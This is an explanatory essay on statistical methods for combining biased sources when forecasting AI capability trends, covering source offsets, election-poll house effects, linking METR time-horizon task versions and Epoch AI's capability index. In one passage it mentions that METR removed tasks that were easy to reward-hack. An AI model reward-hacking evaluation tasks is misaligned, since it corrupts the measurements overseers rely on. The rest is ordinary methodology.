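An analyst with many sources also has to decide how many offsets to estimate. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) replaces separate bias estimates for each study with one pooled estimate, because the separate ones can overfit to random error. If each of ten developers contributed two or three scores, one offset for all developer-reported scores will probably work better than ten, though it hides real differences between developers.

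### Why giving a source less weight may not help

Another common method is to keep the doubtful data but give them less weight. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of using clinical data from one group of patients, such as adults, to draw conclusions about another, such as children. It lists 218 methods from 159 papers. One of the most studied is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the first group's data (how probable the data are for given values of the quantities being estimated) to a power between 0 and 1. At 0 those data have no influence, and at 1 they count in full.

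For a fitted line with normal random errors, a power of 0.5 means counting each outside point as half a point. In the worked example, this reduces the error in the slope only from 0.223 to 0.216, because the discounted points are the only recent ones and still determine where the end of the line goes. Even counting each as a tenth of a point leaves an error of 0.15.

An analyst makes the same mistake by widening the error bars on each of the four points separately. That treats the errors as independent, when all four points are too high together. The model should include one offset shared by all four points.

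Many methods set the weight of the outside data automatically. Wang and colleagues found 184 Bayesian methods, which combine new data with prior assumptions. Of these, 164 give the outside data more weight the more closely those data agree with the target data. But with only a few points from each source, agreement is weak evidence that the outside data are unbiased, as the test for an offset showed.

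### What election polls show about anchors

Pollsters call a polling company's characteristic bias its house effect. *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (Jackman, 2005) estimated house effects for five organisations that published 66 polls before Australia's 2004 election. The model treats each poll result as the sum of true support on that day, the organisation's house effect and sampling error, and lets true support change from day to day.

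Jackman fixed the end of the series at the actual election result. This showed that an online poll had underestimated support for the governing Coalition by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and a mostly face-to-face poll by 4.9 points. Without the election result, the model could not have separated true support from the house effects.

An alternative is to assume that the house effects cancel out. Jackman did this in a version written before the election, but the five polling organisations turned out to have underestimated the Coalition by 2.8 points on average. When biases run in the same direction, as they did here, pooling makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

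Polls can be checked against election results, but there is no equivalent check for measures of AI capability, so an analyst has to choose one source as the reference and measure the others against it. If the reference has a constant error, all the forecast dates shift but the slope of the trend stays correct.

Offsets can also have several parts. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) describes The Economist's model of American elections, which has one term for each pollster's stable bias and others for whether a poll was done by phone or online and whether it sampled registered or likely voters. A capability model could likewise have one term for developer-reported scores and another for the type of scaffold, if there were enough results to separate the two effects.

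### Drift within a source

A free offset works only if the source's error is constant. Suppose the generous source in the worked example is accurate for its first system but overstates the last by a factor of 2.25, with the error growing steadily in between. Its average error is still 0.585 doublings. But growth within that source now looks like 2.78 doublings a year, and a free offset, which relies on that growth, gives an estimate of 2.39.

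| Treatment | Error of the slope with a constant offset | Error with the same average offset, but growing |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the source | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fit a free offset | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Pool | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Partial pooling (τ = 0.585) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The free offset, which protected against a constant error of any size, is now the worst option. Pooling does best here because it relies less on growth within the source, but it would lose that advantage if the average error were larger.

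A forecaster cannot detect the problem from the eight results. The two sources' slopes differ by 0.78, with a standard error of 0.63, so the difference could easily be chance. Even a statistically significant difference could reflect a real speed-up in progress when the second source replaced the first.

Anchor systems, which both sources have measured, remove that ambiguity. A system's true capability is the same in both measurements, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the gap between the sources plus random error. A gap that widens from older to newer anchors is drift. If the independent evaluator can retest only two of the generous source's systems, it should choose the first and the last and run each several times to reduce random error.

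Records of how a source changed its methods can show when its bias may have changed. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) let one pollster's house effect change from the date it began including an online sample. Such a model can estimate the change because other pollsters were surveying the same voters. An analyst could do the same for a developer that changed its scaffold or computing budget on a known date, if another source covers the periods before and after the change.

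An error may also depend on a system's capability instead of the date. Turner and colleagues model biases that grow with the size of a treatment's effect separately from those that do not. In AI, the equivalent of the first kind is an error that changes as systems improve, like the one METR found on SWE-bench Verified.

### The case for dropping a source

One argument for dropping a biased source is that averaging does not remove an unknown bias. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 American polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level campaigns with the results. The polls for a typical election shared an error of about two percentage points, so averaging a hundred of them would still have left an error of about that size. AI developers may likewise share a habit of reporting their best runs.

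This is a good reason not to treat such results as independent, but that doesn't mean an analyst should discard them. In the worked example, the shared error had to exceed a factor of about two before dropping the source was better than pooling it. So the disagreement is about whether anyone can put a credible limit on the error. That is probably possible for a benchmark score that outsiders have repeated on similar systems, but it may not be for a company's estimate of its own productivity.

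A second objection is that doubtful data produce false precision. In the worked example, the pooled line's standard error of 0.15 doesn't account for the offset, so the 95% confidence interval contains the true slope only about 70% of the time. Similarly, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that the usual 95% intervals contained the actual result for 73% of Senate polls.

The remedy is to include the bias in the stated uncertainty. *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis* found that modelling bias widened the range of plausible results, as Turner and colleagues had found before. But there is no standard amount by which to widen an interval. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that total errors in polls were about twice as large as the usual margins implied. A commenter on *Survey Statistics* (2026) objected that bias does not shrink as samples grow, so doubling the margin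 would be wrong for very large or very small polls. Andrew Gelman, a co-author of the polling study, agreed that doubling should not become a general rule.

Relying on one trusted source does not prevent false precision either. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the horizons of the leading models were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. An analyst who dropped every other source would have depended even more heavily on those 14 tasks.

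The most serious objection is that analysts can choose corrections that produce the answer they want. In the worked example, the pooled data give a doubling time of 5.4 months with no correction, 6.5 months if the generous source's results are first divided by two, and 7.4 months if they are divided by three. An analyst who expects slow progress could choose three and justify the choice as caution.

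Drug regulators face the same temptation with much more at stake. The US FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) recommends that companies set the criteria for choosing outside data before searching for it. It also notes that the details of the method can be easier to defend if the company settles them before seeing the results of the trials it will borrow from. The guidance allows an assumed bias term where there is reliable evidence of bias or reason to suspect it, and the FDA often expects companies to discount the outside data as well.

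Someone fitting a capability trend usually knows the old scores, so full blinding is impossible. But they can write down the offset, its uncertainty and the rules for excluding sources before the next model's results appear, and then apply them unchanged. The exclusion rules need to be fixed in advance because an analyst can reach a preferred answer by choosing which sources to drop, as well as by adjusting the offset.

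### The case for keeping a source

Dropping a source can remove the data that matter most for a forecast. In the worked example, it removes the last two years of data, so a forecast that would have extended the line by three years has to extend it by five. It also hides any recent break in the trend. If progress sped up when the second source took over, the remaining four points would not show it.

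Recent data are only useful if changes in the source's results reflect changes in capability. If the source has probably drifted and there are no anchors to correct for it, including its most recent data points may make the forecast worse.

Excluding sources can also introduce selection bias. Turner and colleagues argue that a minimum standard for including studies is arbitrary and can discard valuable evidence, while the studies that meet it may still be biased. An analyst who accepted only METR's time horizons for the AI systems in Costa's sample would have a trend only for closed systems.

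Epoch AI keeps developers' scores in the Epoch Capabilities Index, mainly for older benchmarks, because including benchmarks with a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise. It acknowledges that developers may have published only their best results. To limit the effect, it adds its own evaluations and scores from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model did well. This reduces the bias but does not estimate its size, and it works best where the independent results cover the same period as the developers' scores.

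An evaluator can also publish a doubtful measurement with a warning. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. An analyst could treat results in that range as showing only that the horizon was long.

Before deciding what to do with a biased source, an analyst can refit the trend several times, leaving out a different source each time. This leave-one-source-out check shows how much the forecast depends on each source. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a more gradual version, which varies the weight given to the outside data and then tries different methods of combining them.

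The check measures how much the result depends on a source, but it can't show whether that source is biased. In the worked example, removing the generous source lowers the slope by 0.22 on average, but random error alone would typically change it by 0.42. The check also misses errors that all the sources share. It is of little use when one source supplies most of the data, as METR did in Costa's audit.

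### METR's deliberate use of rough data

In July 2025 METR knowingly used rough data to find out whether time horizons were growing in other fields as they were in software. Measuring every field as carefully as its own tasks would have taken far longer, so it reused nine existing benchmarks. METR used data on how long people took where a benchmark had them, and otherwise estimated the times from available information. The median doubling time across the nine benchmarks was about four months, with a range from 2.5 to 17 months.

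METR estimated a separate trend for each benchmark, each with its own level, so a benchmark's doubling time does not change if its human times are all wrong by the same factor. METR concluded that other fields showed similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Even a threefold error in the human times would be small by comparison.

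Fitting a separate trend to each benchmark does not solve the problem METR found on SWE-bench Verified, where the error in the human times varied with difficulty. Taking the median doubling time limits the effect of any one benchmark with such a fault, because a single doubling time, however wrong, can move the median no further than a neighbouring value. The median does not help if most of the benchmarks share a fault, such as contamination.

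The median from the rough data is close to the 4.3 months that METR later obtained with its revised tasks. The rough data are much less informative about any single field, because a doubling time of 2.5 months means nearly 800-fold growth over two years, while one of 17 months means less than fourfold growth.

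## Joining results from two versions of a benchmark

When a benchmark's tasks become too easy or turn out to contain mistakes, the organisation that runs it often issues a new version. The analyst then has scores for older systems on one version and for newer systems on the other. If the analyst plots both sets of scores as a single trend, any difference between the versions becomes part of the apparent progress.

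METR has published results on two versions of its task set, Time Horizon 1.0 and Time Horizon 1.1. On the first, horizons rose from 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 release of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, a 26-fold increase. On the second, they rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase. An analyst who took GPT-4's result from the first version and GPT-5's from the second would calculate a 40-fold increase, which is wrong for both versions.

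Linking means converting scores from one version to the scale of the other. It depends on anchor systems, which someone has measured on both.

### Fitting a link

The first step is to run some of the old systems on the new version. The analyst then fits a line to the pairs of scores:

g(new) = α + β × g(old)

Here g is the scale the trend uses, which for time horizons is the base-2 logarithm. If β is 1, every system's time horizon changes by the same number of doublings, so the new version has a constant source offset of α. If α is −1, for example, every horizon is half as long on the new version as on the old one.

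If β is not 1, weak and strong systems move by different amounts. Putting the old trend, log₂ h = a + b × D, into the link gives

log₂ h(new) = (α + β × a) + β × b × D

The slope is now β × b, so the new doubling time is the old one divided by β. A doubling time of 200 days becomes 160 days if β is 1.25 and 250 days if β is 0.8. α does not affect the doubling time.

The analyst should therefore test whether β equals 1. If the estimate is precise and close to 1, the analyst can correct for the offset alone. Otherwise, the analyst should use the fitted β to convert the scores and include its uncertainty in the trend estimate.

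In both cases it is best to also publish the trend on each version separately. A link describes how two sets of scores differ but can't establish which set is better. A steeper trend on the new version could mean that the old tasks failed to measure some progress, or that the new tasks suit recent models.

The choice of anchors matters as much as their number. The standard error of β is approximately s/(w × √n), where n is the number of anchors, s is their scatter around the fitted line and w is the standard deviation of their old scores. Doubling the spread of the anchors' old scores therefore reduces the standard error as much as quadrupling the number of anchors. Old, weak systems are often the best anchors, but they are also the ones developers are most likely to withdraw.

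Random error in the old scores makes the link too flat. On average the fitted slope is roughly

β × V/(V + N)

where V is the variance of the anchors' true scores on the old version and N is the variance of the random error in them. If the two are equal, the fitted slope is half what it should be. A simple check is to fit the line the other way round, predicting old scores from new ones, and then invert the slope. If the random errors on the two versions are unrelated, the true β should lie between the two answers, apart from sampling error.

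### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the definitions or human times of another 53, which left 102 unchanged. Most of the tasks it removed or revised were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. METR also switched the software that runs the tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

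The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human baselines for only five of those 31 and used estimated times for the rest. The added long tasks still made the results for strong models more precise. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on the old set of tasks to 2.3 times on the new set.

METR remeasured 14 of the 33 models that had results on the old version. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR also left out models that were far behind the best systems at release, because they were unlikely to affect the trend. That is a good reason to leave them out of a trend line, but they can still be useful anchors.

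METR's announcement gives both horizons, in minutes, for seven of the leading models:

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

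The two weak models moved down and all five strong ones moved up, so the trend became steeper. METR's doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. That is about 20% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher, since 165/131 is 1.26. METR describes progress as 20% more rapid, but that figure is roughly the reduction in doubling time. Horizons grow 6.9-fold a year on the new version and 4.6-fold on the old one. For the period since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 to 89 days.

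The revision itself is responsible for most of the change. Some of it could have come from differences in the systems covered, because METR had 17 leading models on the old version and 11 on the new. But a line fitted only to the seven models in the table gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old horizons and 138 days with the new ones, which is again a 26% difference in growth.

METR notes that 131 days is still inside the old trend's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak evidence that the trend stayed the same. As METR explains, the interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share most of their tasks. Their results should therefore agree much more closely.

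METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new set enough of an improvement to justify a slight change in what it measures. On this view, the doubling times of 165 and 131 days measure slightly different things, and the gap between them partly reflects how much the doubling time depends on which software tasks the evaluator chooses.

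### Why the trend since 2019 stayed at 196 days

METR also fitted a trend for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. It had no results on the new version for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their horizons from the old version with later models' horizons from the new one. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as on the old version alone.

That happened because a point's influence on a slope depends on how far its date is from the average date. In the trend since 2023, the two GPT-4 versions are the earliest points, so lowering them increases the slope. In the trend since 2019, they are near the middle, so lowering them hardly affects the slope, and the earliest points, which have the most influence, did not change.

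For the seven models in the table and the three early ones, replacing the seven's old horizons with the new ones adds about 0.55 doublings a year to the slope since 2023, but only about 0.05 to the slope since 2019. METR found that the long trend fits a straight line slightly less well than before, as one would expect when the middle points drop and the latest ones rise.

The unchanged figure therefore does not independently confirm that progress since 2019 has been measured correctly. If the early models' horizons had shifted in line with a link whose β is 1.26, the doubling time since 2019 would have been about 155 days. One reason to doubt that they would have is that all 73 added tasks came from HCAST, METR's collection of mostly longer tasks, while the weakest models' horizons depend mainly on tasks that take people seconds. Another is that applying the link to GPT-2 would mean extending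 it far below its lowest anchor, at 5.4 minutes. METR could not find out whether 196 or 155 days was closer to the truth without rerunning the early models.

### Separating new tasks from new software

When an evaluator changes its tasks and its software at the same time, comparing old and new results can't separate the two effects. METR therefore also ran some models with the old tasks on the new software, and with the new tasks on the old software. Three models have results for all four combinations, again in minutes:

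| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The gap between GPT-4o's horizon and o3's is a rough measure of the slope. It is 3.35 doublings with the old tasks and old software and 4.57 with the new tasks and new software, a difference of 1.22. Changing only the tasks adds about 0.9 doublings with either software, and changing only the software adds about 0.3 with either set of tasks. So the new tasks account for roughly three quarters of the change, although METR's rounding of GPT-4o's horizons makes that share imprecise.

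This agrees with METR's conclusion that the change of software caused a relatively small part of the revision. The result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 also supports that conclusion. METR ran that model on the new tasks with the old software, before the model was withdrawn, so the change of software cannot explain its 35% fall.

The software affected some models more than others. Of the five models METR compared on the old tasks, only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria. METR suspects these two were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts. A single correction for the software would therefore be wrong for most of the models.

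METR also looked for individual tasks where the software made a difference and found only three. With 170 tasks and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could easily produce that many.

The same comparison shows how noisy a single anchor can be. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the old tasks was 34% longer on Inspect (164 minutes) than on Vivaria (122 minutes), even though its average scores on the two did not differ significantly. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between benchmark versions, not much more than this difference. An analyst who had remeasured only one recent model could have found a wide range of links between the versions.

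### How well the anchors determine the slope

In an audit of forecasting data, Costa fitted a link between two versions of a benchmark, using seven systems measured on both. The slope of the link, β, was 1.206 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's 131. The ends of the interval give 162 and 119 days.

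The seven pairs in METR's January announcement give a slightly higher β of 1.26. Inverting the reverse regression gives 1.28, so random error in the old scores has not lowered this β much. The difference from Costa's figure may come from a curve-fitting correction that METR made in March, after the announcement but before Costa finished collecting data in August. The correction, which METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowered recent models' horizons more than earlier ones, which would reduce β.

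The correction did not get a new version number, so two horizons labelled 1.1 may not be comparable. Some old figures also remain published. METR's online chart used Time Horizon 1.1, but in August 2026 METR's FAQ still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is the version 1.0 result. The January result on version 1.1 was more than an hour longer.

Costa checked the link by leaving out one system at a time, and β stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. This test doesn't show how much β depends on the two GPT-4 versions together. They are close to each other and far below the other anchors, so when one is removed, the other keeps the slope about the same. With both removed, the five models from 2025 give a β of 1.03, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.5. Nearly all the evidence for a tilt comes from the difference between the GPT-4 models and the later ones.

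Some evidence from outside the seven supports that difference. The horizon of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, fell from 9.2 to 5 minutes, and adding it to the anchors leaves β almost unchanged at 1.27. The trend since 2024 also became steeper, even though it excludes both 2023 models. So the new tasks seem to have lowered the horizons of weak models generally.

It is less clear how much ability the lower horizons represent. All three GPT-4 models have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises with task length. Where difficulty is flat, a small change in a model's estimated ability produces a large change in its horizon, so even a fall of 57% may reflect only a small difference between the two sets of tasks. The anchors with the most influence on β are in this range, where horizons are least informative about ability.

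An analyst can use the fitted line to convert GPT-4's horizon, because it is a fair summary of what happened to the weak models. The five recent anchors are more relevant to a trend among recent models with horizons above an hour, but they are compatible with both no tilt and a large one.

### How many anchors a link needs

A test with few anchors can easily miss a tilt that matters. A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Costa calculated that the seven METR anchors give 80% power only if β differs from 1 by about 0.25. A doubling time of 165 days would become 132 days if β were 1.25, or 220 days if it were 0.75.

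The figure follows from the standard error of β, which is about 0.072 in Costa's fit. With seven anchors, an estimate has to be 2.57 standard errors from 1 to be significant at the 5% level. For four out of five estimates to be significant, the true value has to be about 3.5 standard errors from 1, or 3.5 × 0.072 ≈ 0.25.

If the true departure is 0.206, the value Costa observed, the power is 63%, so more than a third of similar studies would miss it. Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy as estimates, because the studies that reach significance are more often those in which chance exaggerated the effect.

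According to Costa, detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 anchors with the same scatter and spread as the seven. METR had only 33 models on the old version, so it would have needed to rerun nearly all of them. A 10% error would still matter, because it would turn 165 days into 150.

Improving the link doesn't require running 31 models. METR remeasured 14, twice as many as Costa used, and with the same scatter and spread, 14 anchors would reduce the detectable departure to about 16%. Adding anchors between 9 and 56 minutes would also help show whether the link should be a straight line, because a smooth tilt looks the same as a sudden step when the only anchors are at the two ends.

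Repeated runs of the same anchors help less, because they reduce only the scatter that comes from chance in individual runs. If a new task happens to suit Claude better than GPT, more runs will measure that quirk more precisely but won't remove it. Costa therefore recommends anchors from several model families and from the whole range of scores.

Tasks can also serve as anchors. Time Horizon 1.1 kept 102 tasks unchanged, so an analyst could calculate each model's horizon from those tasks alone and compare it with the horizon from the full set. If the trend is steeper only on the full set, the new and revised tasks are responsible. But few of the unchanged tasks are long, so they provide limited evidence about the strongest models.

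### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

The natural scale for linking time horizons is logarithmic, because analysts already plot them that way. Percentage scores have no natural scale, and whether a link appears to have a tilt can depend on the scale chosen.

Costa compared six systems that had scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, from law to physics, and gives four possible answers to each question. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten possible answers and more questions that require reasoning. The same six pairs of scores gave these slopes:

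| Scale | What it measures | β |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Logarithm of the odds of a correct answer | 0.976 |
| Probit | Position on a normal curve, in standard deviations | 1.043 |
| Linear | Percentage correct | 1.312 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithm of the percentage correct | 1.984 |

The tests seem to show progress at the same rate on the first two scales, but on the last scale, progress is twice as fast on MMLU-Pro.

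The slopes differ because strong models were already near the top of MMLU, where there is little room to gain percentage points. Suppose one model scores 80% on the old test and 50% on the new one, and a better model scores 90% and 69%. The better model's odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times as high on both tests (9 against 4 on the old test and 2.25 against 1 on the new one), so β is 1 on the logit scale. In percentage points the gains are 10 and 19, so β is 1.9. On the logarithmic scale β is about 2.8.

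Logit and probit scales both suit scores that cannot go above 100%, but Costa points out that neither is uniquely correct. Random guessing would also score 25% on MMLU and about 10% on questions with ten options, so the same low score means different things on the two tests. An analyst could subtract the expected gain from guessing before taking log-odds, which would change β again.

The analyst should link the two versions on the same scale used to fit the trend, and should choose that scale before looking at the slopes. If the forecast differs much between reasonable scales, it should include the range of results.

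Even on the logit scale, the evidence that β is 1 is weak. The 95% interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so progress on MMLU-Pro could be anywhere from about 20% slower to 16% faster. Costa estimates that the test had about a 6% chance of detecting a departure as large as the one observed, barely above its 5% false-positive rate, so its failure to detect one is almost no evidence that β is 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 systems with the same scatter and spread.

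Even with more systems, a link with a β of 1 would show only that scores on the two tests rise together among the systems tested, not that the tests measure the same ability. MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning than MMLU, so a model trained to reason might improve on MMLU-Pro while hardly changing on MMLU. A link fitted to earlier models would then convert its score wrongly. This risk is smaller for METR's revision, because about two thirds of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 came from the previous version.

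### METR's November 2026 tasks

By early 2026, METR's task set was again running short of difficult tasks. Cotra described the set as nearly saturated and blamed this for the very wide interval around METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. In November, METR published results on a third version, TH2, with much longer tasks.

The update also includes tasks without a simple correct answer. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these have no counterpart in the earlier versions, so they are better treated as the start of a new series. A task that every model fails, like the evaluation design task, also can't be used to estimate a slope yet.

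The long tasks with checkable answers continue the earlier series, but they are hard to join to it. The strongest models cannot serve as precise anchors because of METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1. Weak models would fail nearly all the long tasks, so those tasks alone could not measure them. That leaves only a narrow band of fairly strong models, and their old scores are often very uncertain.

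This effect could be large. Claude Opus 4.6's interval on the old tasks spans 3.6 doublings, which implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If an analyst used several anchors with errors of that size, and the anchors' true horizons had a standard deviation of one doubling, the fitted β would be only about 55% of its true value. Converting the earlier trend with this β would give a doubling time almost twice as long as the correct one.

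Weaker anchors would reduce the problem, as long as the new version contains enough shorter tasks to measure them. The accuracy of the new tasks' lengths also matters. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, so evaluators have a strong incentive to estimate the lengths of long tasks instead. If those estimates are too high by a larger factor for longer tasks, β will be above 1 even if the models' success on each task is recorded perfectly. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimates and human baselines in an appendix and robustness checks in a separate section.

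A doubling time measured on the new tasks does not by itself show whether progress has sped up since the previous version. A link with a β of about 1.2, close to what Costa found for the last revision, would shorten a doubling time of 131 days to 109 without any change in the underlying rate. Compared with the 89 days that METR reported for the period since 2024, 109 days would look like a slowdown. To tell a change in the models from a change in the tasks, an analyst has to compare the same systems over the same dates on both versions.

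## Combining many benchmarks on one scale

Linking two versions of a benchmark extends a trend by one version. Measuring a trend over several years requires many benchmarks, because most saturate within a few years or even months. A composite index combines them by using whatever scores exist to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI, in a project that Google DeepMind funded. They adapted item response theory, a family of statistical methods for exams that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as if it were a single exam question with a score between 0% and 100%:

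score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time-horizon curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise with capability, so a benchmark with a steep slope distinguishes models only over a narrow range of capability.

### How overlapping tests connect the models

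Suppose developers release three models a year apart. Model A has scores only on an old benchmark, model C only on a new one, and model B on both.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | none | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | none | 50% | 4 |

Assume for now that both tests have a slope of 1, and set the old test's difficulty at 0. The log-odds of a model's score, ln(score/(1 − score)), then give how far the model is above the test. A's 50% has log-odds of 0, so A is at 0. B's 88% has log-odds of 2, so B is at 2. On the new test, B's 12% has log-odds of −2, so the test is 2 units above B, at 4. C scores 50% on it, so C is also at 4.

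A and C have no test in common, but they are 4 units apart on the index. The formula predicts that A would score about 2% on the new test and C about 98% on the old one, so neither test could have measured that distance well by itself. Averaging the raw scores would show no progress, because every model averages 50%. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found the same weakness of simple averages in simulations with sparse data, but it generated the data from an item-response model, which favours item-response methods.

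The example works only because it assumes the slopes. With one shared model, the four scores can't determine the new test's slope. If that slope were 2, the new test's difficulty and C's capability would both be 3. Progress in the second year would then be 1 unit instead of 2, so the same scores would show a slowdown.

Scores from a second model that took both tests could settle the question, but only if they were well away from 0% and 100%. For example, a model at 1 on the scale, which would get 73% on the old test, should get 4.7% on the new one if the slope is 1 and 1.8% if it is 2. On a 100-question test, those scores differ by only about three answers.

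Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with three or fewer scores. They then estimated 253 quantities, about one for every five scores, by finding the values that together best fit the data. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

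The fit doesn't use release dates. When the researchers then plotted the leading models by date, they found that capability had grown by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### Which scores go into the ECI

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. It uses outside leaderboards for another 32, such as ARC-AGI and Terminal-Bench, and scores reported by developers for the other 14. Those 14 all came out before 2023, as MMLU and HellaSwag did, except for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark from 2024.

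The old benchmarks cannot separate today's leading models, but they are needed to place models from 2023 on the scale, because those models would score close to zero on many of the newest tests. The scale omits earlier models, for which the data are too sparse.

Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing counts as zero, and stretches the scores on benchmarks with known errors so that the best achievable result counts as 100%. For example, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 of the first FrontierMath were faulty, so a raw score of 40% on those tiers becomes about 70%.

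If a model has several results on one benchmark, from different reasoning settings or hosting companies, the index uses only the highest. This suits an index of what models can do at their best. But it inflates scores, as publishing the best of several runs does, and the inflation grows somewhat over time if newer models have more settings than older ones did.

The way benchmarks are divided also affects the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers stay the same.

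The ECI now includes METR's time horizons among its inputs. Epoch AI left them out at first, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so the index and METR's trend used to be based on separate data. Comparing the two is now partly circular, though one benchmark out of 59 probably has little effect.

### What a bias in the old scores would do

Epoch AI responds to the charge of cherry-picking by combining developers' scores with its own benchmark runs and independent leaderboards. How much the bias still distorts the results depends on whether it differs between models tested on the same benchmark.

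In the example, suppose the developers of A and B both overstated their scores on the old test by half a unit of log-odds, reporting 62% and 92%. The gap between A and B is still 2 units, and the new test still puts C 2 units above B. The fit estimates the old test to be half a unit easier than it is, and the trend doesn't change. If only A's developer overstated its score, A's estimated ability would rise to 0.5, and growth over the two years would fall from 4 units to 3.5.

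An equal bias in percentage points does not cancel out. Adding five points, the average gap in SPAR Research's comparison, to both old scores raises A by 0.2 units and B by 0.6, which makes the trend too steep.

A bias that raises only the earliest models' scores makes long-run growth look too slow. If the bias fades partway through the record, it lowers the measured growth rate early on but not later, so steady progress looks like an acceleration.

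Ho and colleagues tested for a related bias by comparing benchmarks that at least one of eight large developers had reported with benchmarks that none of them had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large about 22% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

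That test used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so it is weak evidence about the developer-reported part of the ECI, which is nearly all older. Still, an error of that size would distort the long-term trend only slightly. If the earliest models' scores were 0.12 units too high and the error shrank steadily to zero over three years, a true growth rate of 0.55 units per year would appear as 0.51.

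### Why published values change

A new result for one model can change the values of others, because one fit produces them all. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed.

The published scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so new evidence about the gap between those two models changes every other gap. If a refit found that GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10% larger relative to other gaps, those gaps and the slope of a trend among other models would shrink by about 9%.

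Ho and colleagues' results give an idea of how large such changes can be. When they added data from before 2023, the estimated gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell from 1.05 to 0.99 units. They also refitted their statistical model 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

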